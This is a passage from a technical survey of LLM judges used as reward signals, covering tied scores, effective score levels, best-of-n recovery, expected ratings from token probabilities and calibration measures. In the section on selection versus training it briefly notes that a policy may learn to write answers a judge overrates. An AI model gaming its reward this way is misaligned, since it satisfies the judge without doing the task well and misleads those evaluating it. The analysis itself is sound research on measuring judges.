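Without training a model, researchers can measure how often a judge gives tied or inconsistent scores. They have the judge score a fixed set of answers, then compare the scores with each other, with scores from a second call, or with a reference.

### How much of the scale judges use

Widening a judge's scale adds fewer distinct scores in practice than the scale allows. In an extreme case, Li, Gao and colleagues (*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, 2025) asked Llama3-70B to score how well an answer followed a safety rule, using any number between 0 and 1. It returned 0, 0.5 or 1 in most cases, so they switched to using the token probabilities of "yes" and "no".

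Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, measured this on a larger scale. They took 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers by many models, and had three judges score all of them in several formats with greedy decoding. On a 0–100 scale the judges used between 33 and 37 different values, and between 75% and 99.6% of their scores were multiples of five. Counting values still overstates the resolution, since a score that appears once counts as much as one that appears thousands of times. Gondara and colleagues therefore compute an effective number of levels:

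effective levels = 1 / (probability that two random answers get the same score)

A judge that used ten scores equally often would tie 10% of random pairs and have ten effective levels. The ranges below cover the three judges.

| Format | Effective levels | Prompts where the top score is tied | Top-scored answer is also GPT-4's top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
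| 1–5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0–100 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |

Going from 5 possible scores to 101 doubles or triples the number of effective levels. The extra levels carry some information, because agreement with GPT-4 rises at each step for all three judges. A random pick would agree 36% of the time. But GPT-4 is also a language model, so the last column shows agreement between models rather than accuracy.

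The preference for round numbers is already present in the token probabilities. Wang and colleagues, whose risk-averse readouts were discussed earlier, found that when GPT-4o rates answers on a 99-point scale after writing out its reasoning, it gives each multiple of five an average probability of 0.036 and each adjacent number 0.002. Multiples of five therefore receive about two thirds of the probability, although they make up about a fifth of the scale.

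*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can strongly favor certain numbers. GPT-5-mini scored the same answers on thirteen numerical ranges, and the results were rescaled to 0–100. Changing only the range moved 14.2% of scores by more than 10 points from their values on the 0–5 scale. In a further test with a range of 6.2 to 7.2, the judge's most common score was 7.0, given 58.5% of the time. On the 0–5 scale, it gave the maximum 78.9% of the time, enough to tie at least 62% of random pairs. Some of those top marks were probably deserved, since several benchmarks consist of mathematics, science and coding problems that the model often solves.

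Breaking ties helps only if the judge then puts the answers in the right order. Girrbach and colleagues had twelve judges rate pairs of answers on a 1–5 and a 1–10 scale and compared the results with GPT-4's preferences. Averaged over the judges, their figures come to:

| Scale | Right order | Tied | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 34% | 53% | 13% |
| 1–10 | 43% | 36% | 21% |

The longer scale removed about a third of the ties, but wrong orderings rose by almost half as much as ties fell. If a tie counts as half right, accuracy rose only from 60.4% to 61.0%. The effect differed between judges. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, right orderings rose by 11 points and wrong ones by 4, while for the 8-billion version both rose by 10. The result is weaker than in Gondara and colleagues' study, perhaps partly because Girrbach and colleagues sampled their ratings at temperature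 0.7, so noise separated some of the pairs.

Comparisons with human ratings don't clearly favour long scales either. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six language models rated 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Agreement between the average human and the average model was highest on 0–5 and lowest on 0–10, though the best scale varied by benchmark. The raters could use fractions on every scale, so the study tests the effect of the numerical range, not the number of levels. It also measures absolute agreement, which a constant shift in the scores lowers, even though such a shift makes no difference to GRPO.

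### Ties among answers to the same prompt

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) is the most detailed audit of ties within a prompt. It covers 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Each prompt has four answers of broadly similar quality, three from Llama-3.3-70B (one with a different system prompt) and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Each answer has a stored reference score between 0 and 1. GPT-5, run at temperature 0, rated each answer separately on a scale of 0 to 100 and was told to return only a whole number.

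GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores across the whole dataset. It gave the same score to both answers in 66.5% of pairs from the same prompt, compared with 16.1% in the reference scores. By Gondara and colleagues' formula, a 66.5% tie rate corresponds to 1.5 effective levels.

Landesberg then used the scores for *best-of-n* selection, which means sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score, with ties broken at random. The main measure is *recovery*, the share of the possible gain over a random pick that the judge achieves:

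recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best pick − random pick)

where each term is an average reference score. If four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick is worth 0.74 on average and the best pick 0.90. A judge that ties all four has a recovery of 0%.

GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random picks. Its scores still had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. Most of that agreement was about which prompts had good answers overall. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Subtracting each prompt's average score lowered the correlation to 0.27. GRPO makes the same subtraction, so the lower figure is the relevant one for training. Errors in the reference scores probably lower this correlation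 somewhat, since they matter more once the large differences between prompts are removed.

Even when GPT-5 gave two answers different scores, its ranking matched the reference's only 67.6% of the time.

Including obviously bad answers in the benchmark would have hidden these problems. The dataset has a fifth answer to each prompt, which a model wrote to be unhelpful. Including it raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the other four. Landesberg also tried calibration, fitting a rising curve from judge scores to reference scores for five judges. This improved the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery practically unchanged, because a rising curve can't reorder answers or separate tied ones.

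The five judges differed widely on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

All five used the same kind of scale, so the 21% is not a general property of 0–100 ratings.

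### Can the judge tell tied answers apart?

A judge might tie two answers because it can't detect a difference, or because it detects one that the rating doesn't reflect. The first problem calls for a better judge, while a better way of extracting the score could help with the second.

Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs of answers that GPT-5 had already rated one at a time. This time GPT-5 saw both answers together and chose A, B or a tie, with instructions to declare a tie only if the two were indistinguishable.

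| Method | Tied pairs | Agreement with reference when not tied | Recovery (best of two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

Separate ratings had tied 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. GPT-5 chose a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% where the reference scores were close to 94.1% where they were far apart. Overall, it was about as accurate on these pairs as separate ratings had been on the pairs they didn't tie, which suggests that the tied pairs were not especially hard to judge.

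That shows that GPT-5 could distinguish the answers, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5 had already made finer distinctions that its separate ratings left out. A judge that reads one answer has nothing to compare it with, and an omission or a clumsy explanation may become obvious only next to a better answer. Measuring how much the ratings left out would require the token probabilities from the rating call.

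Landesberg also ran a control for the coarseness of the scale on 3,741 prompts with four answers each. Rounding GPT-5's ratings to a 20-level scale changed the tie rate from 65.1% to 65.2% and left recovery at 20.7%. The same control also changed almost nothing on three other datasets, including one of mathematics problems with known answers. Landesberg concludes that coarse scoring can't be the whole explanation, but the control is weak support for this because GPT-5's ratings already had only about 20 values before the rounding. It shows that removing unused resolution does no harm, but gives little evidence about what adding resolution would do.

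A simulation in the same paper varied the number of score levels while holding the judge's underlying noise constant. Recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. Twenty levels therefore work nearly as well as continuous scores if the judge spreads its scores over them. GPT-5 had difficulty because it mostly used only one or two levels for answers to the same prompt.

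Breaking the ties by averaging repeated ratings helped less than comparing answers directly. On 500 prompts, averaging five ratings per answer cut the share of prompts with a tied top score from 99% to 29%, but raised correct picks only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

Direct comparison didn't always win either. With four answers there are six possible pairs, and Landesberg compared judging all six with rating the four answers separately:

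| Judge | Prompts | Four ratings | All six comparisons | Comparisons at the same token cost as the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

These recovery rates were higher with separate ratings for both judges, and the full set of comparisons used more than twice as many tokens. The samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far from its 21.0% in the main audit that the two can't be compared. In an earlier analysis with incomplete pairwise data, pairwise judging did better, raising recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%. Pairwise judging clearly removes ties, but it is still uncertain whether it improves a choice among four answers.

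Gondara and colleagues' results suggest that a low tie rate can be misleading. When their three judges compared every pair of answers to a prompt, the top score was tied for only 4–10% of prompts. Yet for all three judges, the winner matched GPT-4's top answer less often than under 0–100 ratings. The judges compared each pair in only one order and had position biases, which can keep ties rare regardless of answer quality. One judge, Nemotron, picked the first-listed of four answers 67.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

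### What happens when the judge scores the same answer again

In Girrbach and colleagues' study, each judge rated each answer ten times. The most consistent judges, such as Qwen2.5-70B, gave their most common rating for a given answer on 70–80% of calls, while others did so on only 40–50%.

For GRPO the order of the answers within a group matters more than exact matches. Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, a paper mainly about a training method for noisy ratings, measured how stable that order is. They sampled eight answers from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 1,000 UltraFeedback prompts and had the larger Qwen3-30B rate every answer 16 times from 1 to 10 at temperature 1. They treated the 16 calls as separate judges and computed *Kendall's W*, which measures how well several rankings agree.

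To calculate W, rank the eight answers within each call and add up each answer's ranks over all the calls. If the calls agree, good answers collect low totals and bad ones high totals. If the rankings are random, all the totals end up close together. With m calls, n answers and rank totals R₁ to Rₙ,

W = 12 · Σ(Rᵢ − mean(R))² / (m² · (n³ − n))

W is 1 if every call gives the same ranking, and averages 1/m, here about 0.06, if the rankings are random.

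The median W over the 1,000 prompts was 0.614, with a long tail of lower values. This corresponds to an average rank correlation of (16 × 0.614 − 1)/15, or about 0.59, between two calls. A second call on the same group would therefore preserve much of the ranking but reorder many of the close answers. Patel and colleagues conjecture that stable training needs a W of at least 0.9. A judge with the median W would need to average about six calls per answer to reach that level, according to the Spearman-Brown formula, which estimates how averaging improves reliability.

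A judge whose scores barely change between calls can still have a low W, because slight noise is enough to reorder answers of nearly equal quality. Patel and colleagues found that average scores varied mainly by prompt, as in Landesberg's audit, so small differences within a group probably explain part of the result. Ties can also lower W. If a judge gives the same four answers a 7 and the other four an 8 on every call, it is perfectly repeatable, but its W is 0.76 unless the formula corrects for ties. The paper's description of the study doesn't mention such a correction.

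Some answers got very different scores across repeated calls. The standard deviation over 16 calls reached about 4.5, which is close to the maximum on a 1–10 scale and requires roughly half the ratings to be 1 and half to be 10. This is the most extreme value among 8,000 answers, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are, although the paper takes it as a sign that they are frequent.

In the paper's training runs, this judge returns only a short structured output containing the score, with no reasoning before it. If the audit used the same format, almost all of the variation comes from sampling the rating, and using the expected rating instead of a sampled one would remove it.

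### Selecting an answer is not training

Landesberg ran no training and describes any conclusion about reinforcement learning as an analogy. This caution is justified because ties and scoring errors affect best-of-n selection and training differently. Best-of-n selection needs a single winner, so a tie for the top score leaves the choice to chance, whereas GRPO can still learn from a group with such a tie if another answer scores lower. Training also combines updates from many prompts, which averages out random errors but lets a consistent bias build up.

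The answers also differ, because Landesberg's main dataset mixes models and system prompts, while a GRPO group comes from one policy. In a small pilot with 24 prompts and four answers per prompt from a single model, GPT-4.1-mini tied 69.4% of pairs and its recovery was only 2.2%. A policy also changes during training and may learn to write the kind of answer that the judge overrates, which no audit of fixed answers can detect.

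Gondara and colleagues did test their scores in training, but with supervised fine-tuning on the selected answers rather than reinforcement learning. They trained 66 models and had four other judges evaluate them. Models trained on selected answers generally beat those trained on random ones, but no scoring format beat another according to more than one judge. Accept-or-reject scoring did worse than the 1–5 scale in all twelve comparisons, but most of the differences were too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance.

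## Offline tests of token probabilities and averaged samples as continuous scores

When GPT-5 saw two answers side by side, it could usually rank pairs that its separate ratings had tied. Two kinds of score might break such ties without a direct comparison. One is the expected rating, computed from the token probabilities of a single call, and the other is the average of several sampled ratings. These scores rarely tie exactly, and researchers have tested, mostly on labelled pairs of answers, whether they also put the tied answers in the right order.

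### Extracting a score from log-probabilities

*G-Eval* (2023), an early method of this kind, weights each possible rating by the probability of its token. The usual calculation has five steps:

1. Tell the judge to write its rating in a fixed place, such as between two tags, and find the position of the rating token in the output.
2. Read the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens at that position and convert them to probabilities.
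3. Discard the tokens that aren't ratings.
4. Divide the remaining probabilities by their sum.
5. Multiply each rating by its probability and add up the results.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *TrustJudge* that *G-Eval* leaves out step 4, so stray tokens can lower an answer's score. However, their own printed formula applies the softmax function, which exponentiates its inputs and divides each result by their total, to the probabilities themselves. In the first section's example, a judge put 0.1 on 6, 0.6 on 7 and 0.3 on 8. The formula gives each of the other seven ratings on the 1–10 scale a weight of e⁰ = 1 before the division, which lowers the expected rating from 7.2 to 5.7. The paper's text, however, describes converting the probabilities to logits first, and a softmax over log-probabilities is the same as step 4.

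Ratings that span two tokens cause larger errors. Some tokenizers split "10" into "1" and "0". If the judge puts 0.7 on 9 and 0.3 on 10, a program that reads only the first token assigns the 0.3 to "1" and computes 6.6 instead of 9.3. One solution is a scale that stops at 9, which Wang and colleagues used for the main comparisons in their study of rating distributions. Another is to replace the numbers with letters, as Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. A third is to compute the probability of each complete label, which takes more work on a scale with 100 labels.

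A judge can also spread one verdict over several spellings. If it puts 0.5 on "Yes", 0.3 on "yes" and 0.2 on "No", a program that recognizes only the capitalized words reports 0.71 instead of 0.80. Adding the probabilities of each verdict's spellings solves this if the program lists every spelling. In reinforcement learning, the error matters most when the mix of spellings differs between answers in the same group, because then subtracting the group mean doesn't remove it.

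Some providers limit or hide token probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash returns at most 20 log-probabilities per token, which can cover a 20-letter scale but not 100 ratings. According to Kwok and colleagues, the public interfaces to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 return none. A developer who wants one of these models as a judge has to average sampled ratings or pass the model's reasoning to a second model that exposes probabilities.

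### The mean against the mode

Wang and colleagues compared the expected rating with the most likely one for four judges, in three prompt formats, with and without written reasoning. The expected rating was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The table gives the results for answers rated separately from 1 to 9 on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected answer. A tie counts as half right.

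| Judge | Most likely rating, no reasoning | Expected rating, no reasoning | Most likely rating, after reasoning | Expected rating, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 60.4% | 63.8% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 64.3% | 64.6% |

Nearly all of the gain without reasoning comes from ties, at least for the two judges with published tie figures. GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied 17% of the pairs, and the expected rating put 72% of those in the right order. Random tie-breaking would get 50% right, so the expected rating adds 0.17 × 22 = 3.7 points on tied pairs, out of a total gain of 4.0. Llama-3.1-8B tied 35% of the pairs, and the expected rating ordered 69% of those correctly, which accounts for 6.7 of its 7.1 points. The judges' probabilities therefore contained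 information that the most likely ratings left out, though they still put about three in ten of the tied pairs in the wrong order.

With 99 points on the scale instead of 9, ties among the most likely ratings fell from 35% to 24% for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o. The expected rating still ordered 70% of Llama's tied pairs and 73% of GPT-4o's correctly, so the longer scale did not make it unnecessary. The risk-averse mean, which subtracts a penalty for possible low ratings, added only 0.4 percentage points to GPT-4o's accuracy and 0.6 to Llama's.

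*TrustJudge* argues against using the most likely rating as the score by proving that it can give two different probability distributions the same score. Suppose a judge puts 0.55 on 4 and 0.45 on 5 for one answer, and 0.9 on 4 and 0.1 on 3 for another. The most likely rating is 4 for both, while the expected ratings are 4.45 and 3.9. The proof can't show that the first answer is better, because that depends on the judge.

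The expected rating loses information too. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-point scale on which one judge splits its probability equally between 1 and 3 and another puts all of it on 2. Both expected ratings are 2. In training, an answer that the judge considers equally likely to be excellent or terrible would get the same reward as one it is certain is mediocre.

*TrustJudge* measures how often a judge's separate scores for two answers are inconsistent with its direct comparison of them. On 10,800 pairs, Llama-3.1-70B was inconsistent 23.3% of the time with ratings from 1 to 5, and 14.9% with expected ratings on a finer scale. Both the finer scale and the use of expected ratings contribute to the difference. Tied scores count as inconsistent if the comparison picks a winner, so nearly any method that breaks ties has an advantage. The measure also doesn't test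 accuracy, since a judge's scores and comparisons can agree but be wrong.

The same paper tested direct comparisons for contradictions such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The baseline judged each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed. Most of the contradictions involved ties. *TrustJudge* instead uses the judge's probabilities to resolve ambiguous pairs, for instance by adding each outcome's probability across the two orders and choosing the outcome with the largest total. At best, this reduced the contradiction rate for Llama-3.1-70B from 15.2% to 4.4%.

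### Finer scales, repeated calls and separate criteria

Kwok and colleagues combined the expected rating with two other ways of refining a score. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads a task and two attempts at it by AI agents, and gives each attempt one of 20 letters. The score of an attempt is

R = (1 / CK) · Σ p(v | criterion c, call k) · φ(v)

where the sum runs over C criteria, K repeated calls and all the letters v, and φ(v) is the number that a letter stands for. The three criteria are whether the attempt meets the task's requirements, whether its output has the right format, and whether the logs are free of error messages. They measured accuracy on Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, as the share of pairs in which the successful attempt got the higher score.

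| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 score token to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| 1 call to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| 1 criterion to 3 | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

The first row may compare reading one token probability with reading twenty, rather than a short scale with a long one. A scale with one level would give every attempt the same score, and elsewhere the paper describes this experiment as varying the number of token probabilities it extracts. The paper attributes the gain to better separation, measured as the average score gap between successful and failed attempts divided by the gap's standard deviation. This ratio rose only from 0.775 to 0.799. If the gaps were normally distributed, that increase would add about 0.7 points of accuracy, not the reported 4.4.

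The paper counts every tie as a failure when it measures accuracy, which favours continuous scores. Ordinary ratings from the same judge tied on 26.7% of pairs with one call and 5.5% with the average of 16. Half credit for ties is fairer for reinforcement learning. In a two-answer group, a tie produces no update, and a random ordering produces none on average because it pushes the policy the right way or the wrong way equally often.

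This changes the result of one of the paper's main comparisons. To get continuous scores from GPT-5.5, Kwok and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the task, both attempts and GPT-5.5's written reasoning, then read Gemini's token probabilities. They compared these scores with GPT-5.5's own ratings from 1 to 10. The fourth column below shows the accuracy of the ratings when each tie counts as half correct.

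| Calls averaged | GPT-5.5 ratings, right | GPT-5.5 ratings, tied | Right, with ties as half | Continuous scores, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 10.9% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 7.0% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 5.0% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

The advantage disappears when ties get half credit. With one call, the continuous scores removed all the ties, but right orderings rose by 5.2 points and wrong ones by 5.7, about the same as breaking the ties by coin flip. GPT-4o's probabilities did much better, ordering 72% of its ties correctly. This gap is probably partly due to GPT-5.5 having already written out its analysis, which left little uncertainty in the second model's scores.

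In another example from the paper, the probabilities did help. Two agents had to speed up a database query, and only one of them checked its result properly. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the pair 100 times.

| Readout | Right | Tied | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely rating, 1–5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected rating, 1–5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected rating, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

If these two attempts formed a group, standard GRPO would give the better one an average advantage of +0.12 with the most likely rating, +0.38 with the expected rating on the short scale and +0.54 with the expected rating on the long scale. But the expected rating would push the policy the wrong way in 31 of 100 updates on the short scale and 23 of 100 on the long one, while the most likely rating would do so in none. This pair is the paper's illustrative example, so it doesn't show how typical these numbers are.

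As a way of selecting answers, the full method recovered a moderate share of the possible gain. GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks on an average attempt, and 92.1% if a perfect judge picked the best of five. The method reached 86.5%, a recovery of 38% by Landesberg's measure. (Kwok and colleagues also tried the score as a training reward.)

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran the same selection method with another judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, using its written ratings instead of token probabilities. On 36 tasks where some of five attempts had passed and others had failed, the method picked a successful attempt for 24. A figure released by Kwok and colleagues corresponds to about 28 with token probabilities, but their judge was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the use of token probabilities may not explain the difference.

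Sun and colleagues also observe that 139 of their 180 scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. Some of this clustering may come from the selection method, which puts scores on a 0–1 scale and converts the difference between two scores into a win probability with the logistic function σ. Because that difference lies between −1 and 1, the win probability can only range from 0.27 to 0.73. In training, such compression would shrink the updates only if the rewards were not divided by their standard deviation.

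### No single best scale

Kwok and colleagues used 20 levels on four benchmarks, but they compared different numbers of levels on only one of them, with a single judge. Liu and colleagues tested five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of dataset and judge. The judges had 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the prompts asked for a score without reasoning. Each scale was the best in at least one combination. On every scale, expected ratings usually correlated more strongly with human scores than the most likely ratings did.

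The better scale depended on the task, even for the same judge. When Gemma-2-9B scored on a 1–10 scale instead of 1–5, its rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.14 to 0.18 on translations, but fell from 0.47 to 0.45 on dialogue and from 0.41 to 0.38 on general helpfulness.

Choosing the scale and readout on labelled examples worked only slightly better than always taking expected ratings on a 1–10 scale, so a developer without labelled data loses little by doing the latter. In a test with 24 combinations, choosing on one part of the data and measuring on another gave an average correlation of 0.187, compared with 0.181 for expected ratings on a fixed 1–10 scale and 0.149 on a fixed 1–5 scale. The best choice in hindsight would have reached 0.257, so small differences between scales on a validation set are a poor guide to which scale will work best on other data.

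Liu and colleagues also trained a model to combine the outputs of six judges. Its average correlation was 0.263 when it used only the judges' most likely ratings, 0.310 when it used only their expected ratings, and 0.367 when it used both. Using a stronger judge made more difference than these refinements. On four test sets, DeepSeek-V3.2 alone averaged 0.571, compared with 0.497 for the combined small judges.

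These correlations cover whole datasets. Agreement among answers to the same prompt may be much weaker, as it was in Landesberg's audit.

### Reasoning narrows the distribution

Written reasoning removes much of the spread that the expected rating depends on. Wang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of GPT-4o's rating distribution on RewardBench was about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without reasoning and 0.3 points with it. When GPT-4o compared two answers directly, reasoning reduced the standard deviation from 0.065 to 0.002 on a 0–1 scale, which makes the probability of its verdict almost as coarse as the verdict itself.

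Averaged over the four judges in the earlier table, the expected rating therefore added only 2.3 points of accuracy with reasoning, compared with 7.4 points without it. For Prometheus-2-7B with reasoning, the mean was 64.6% accurate and the mode 64.3%. According to Wang and colleagues, this happens because the judge starts out uncertain, writes an argument for one conclusion, and then gives the rating that follows from it.

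They conclude that reasoning often harms a judge. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they asked for only a brief explanation and generated one per judgement with greedy decoding. Reasoning also helped the smaller judges in direct comparisons. On MT-Bench, a set of pairs with human preferences, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 33.4% when it had to choose without reasoning first.

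Sampling several traces and averaging their scores can restore the spread. GenRM, the method from *Generative Verifiers* (2024), averages the probability of "Yes" over sampled critiques. Averaging the written ratings also works. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with judges they had trained to reason and then score a single answer from 0 to 10, with up to one decimal place. They evaluated the judges on PPE, a benchmark that combines human preferences with pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.

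| Readout | J1 8B | J1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy score | 54.5% | 57.8% |
| One sampled score | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| Mean of 32 sampled scores | 60.4% | 70.0% |

Ties again account for part of the gain. On the half of PPE with objectively correct answers, greedy scoring produced ties on 9.4% of pairs for the smaller judge and 13.7% for the larger one, and the paper appears to count these as errors. Giving ties half credit would raise greedy accuracy from 53.8% to 58.5% for the smaller judge and from 65.0% to 71.9% for the larger. Averaging 32 traces gave 60.7% and 74.8%, so it still adds at least two or three points. The extra traces did better than breaking ties by coin flip, unlike the second model's probabilities in the GPT-5.5 experiment.

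Whitehouse and colleagues also trained judges to compare two answers directly. A majority vote over 32 traces raised these judges' accuracy on PPE by only about one point, to 61.3% for the smaller judge and 70.4% for the larger one. Averaging removed most of the ties and noise from separate scoring, which raised its accuracy from well below that of direct comparison to almost the same level. Separate scoring also scales better to large groups, because eight answers need eight scores per round of sampling, compared with 28 direct comparisons.

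A training run can either read the spread of scores from the token probabilities of a judge that answers at once, or sample it from a judge that reasons first. Reasoning may give better verdicts on difficult answers, but it takes many more tokens. J1's separate-scoring judge typically writes 300 to 400 tokens before its score. With 32 traces for each of eight answers, it would write roughly 77,000 to 102,000 tokens to grade one group, while a judge without reasoning needs only eight rating tokens. Sampling fewer traces would use fewer tokens but leave more noise in the rewards.

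## How well judges' confidence matches their accuracy

Token probabilities and averaged samples give a judge's scores more levels, but finer scores aren't necessarily calibrated. Researchers check calibration by comparing scores with known outcomes on a fixed set of answers. They use several measures, and the ranking of judges can depend on which one they use.

### Four measures on ten answers

Suppose a judge scores ten answers, six of which are correct. It gives five answers a 0.9 probability of being correct, and four of those are correct. It gives the other five a 0.3 probability, and two of those are correct.

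*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the scores into bins, usually of width 0.1, and averages the gap between score and accuracy, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) · |accuracy in the bin − mean score in the bin|

For this judge it is 0.5 · |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 · |0.4 − 0.3| = 0.10.

The *Brier score*, used earlier with a minus sign as a reward, is here the mean squared difference between score and outcome. *Log-loss* is the mean of −log(probability given to the actual outcome). Both are lower for better judges, but log-loss penalizes confident errors more heavily. The wrong answer scored 0.9 adds 0.81 to the Brier sum and 2.30 to the log-loss sum. With a score of 0.99, it would add 0.98 and 4.61.

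*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The judge orders 12 of them correctly, ties 10 and reverses 2, so its AUROC is (12 + 5)/24 = 0.71. Random scores would average 0.5.

The table compares this judge with three others on the same ten answers.

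| Scores | ECE | Brier score | Log-loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.210 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.294 | 1.39 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The last judge always states the base rate, the overall share of correct answers. Like the earlier judge that gave every answer 0.5, it is perfectly calibrated but useless as a reward. The Brier score penalizes this lack of separation. The first judge's Brier score is 0.24 (the variance of the outcomes), minus 0.04 for separating a group that is 80% correct from one that is 40% correct, plus 0.01 for miscalibration. The base-rate judge gets no deduction for separation because it gives every answer the same score.

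Like the overall correlations discussed earlier, AUROC can mislead if it pools answers to different prompts. Suppose the policy gets 90% of its answers right on half of the prompts and 10% on the other half, and a judge reports each prompt's pass rate as its confidence in every answer. The judge's ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.90, even though it gives all the answers to any one prompt the same score.

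Most of the studies below measure whether a judge is more confident when its *verdict* is right, which is slightly different from how well its rewards separate good answers from bad ones. A judge that is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident has a confidence AUROC of only 0.5, because its confidence is the same whether its verdict is right or wrong. Its rewards of 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no" still separate good answers from bad ones well.

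### Platt scaling

The standard repair for miscalibrated scores is *Platt scaling*, which fits a curve with two parameters to labelled examples:

calibrated probability = σ(a · z + b)

Here z is the judge's raw score, for instance the log-odds log(q/(1 − q)) of its probability q. The fitted a and b minimize log-loss. A slope a below 1 pulls overconfident scores towards the middle, and b shifts all scores up or down, which helps with a judge that is too generous or too strict. For the first judge in the table, a = 0.59 and b = 0.09 turn probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 into 0.8 and 0.4. *Temperature scaling* sets b = 0 and fits only a.

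As long as a is positive, Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order, which is why the first three AUROCs in the table are equal. The advantages can still change, as in the earlier example of halved log-odds (a = 0.5 and b = 0). But if the developer uses log-odds as the reward, Platt scaling is a linear rescaling, which standard GRPO cancels.

### How overconfident judges are

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. They measured confidence by asking the judge to state it, by counting how many of ten sampled verdicts agreed, and, where available, by reading the probability of the verdict token. The table shows the ECE of each measure for five of the judges.

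| Judge | Accuracy | Stated | Ten votes | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77–85% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55–56% | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42–43% | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 19–23% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

GPT-4.1 was overconfident in every bin, with token probabilities that averaged about 98% while it was right 63% of the time. Stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than token probabilities for six of the eight judges that had both measures. Voting across repeated judgments did not fix overconfidence either, since a judge can make the same mistake ten times in a row.

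These figures may exaggerate the problem. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, which suggests that a pair counted as correct only if the judge picked the right answer in both orders. If so, the ECE compares confidence in a single choice with success on a stricter test.

Landesberg also found, on 490 pairs, that stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities. The first method asked the judge for the probability that A was better, and the second read the judge's token probabilities for "A" and "B".

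| Range of P(A is better) | Stated: mean | Stated: A won | Token: mean | Token: A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
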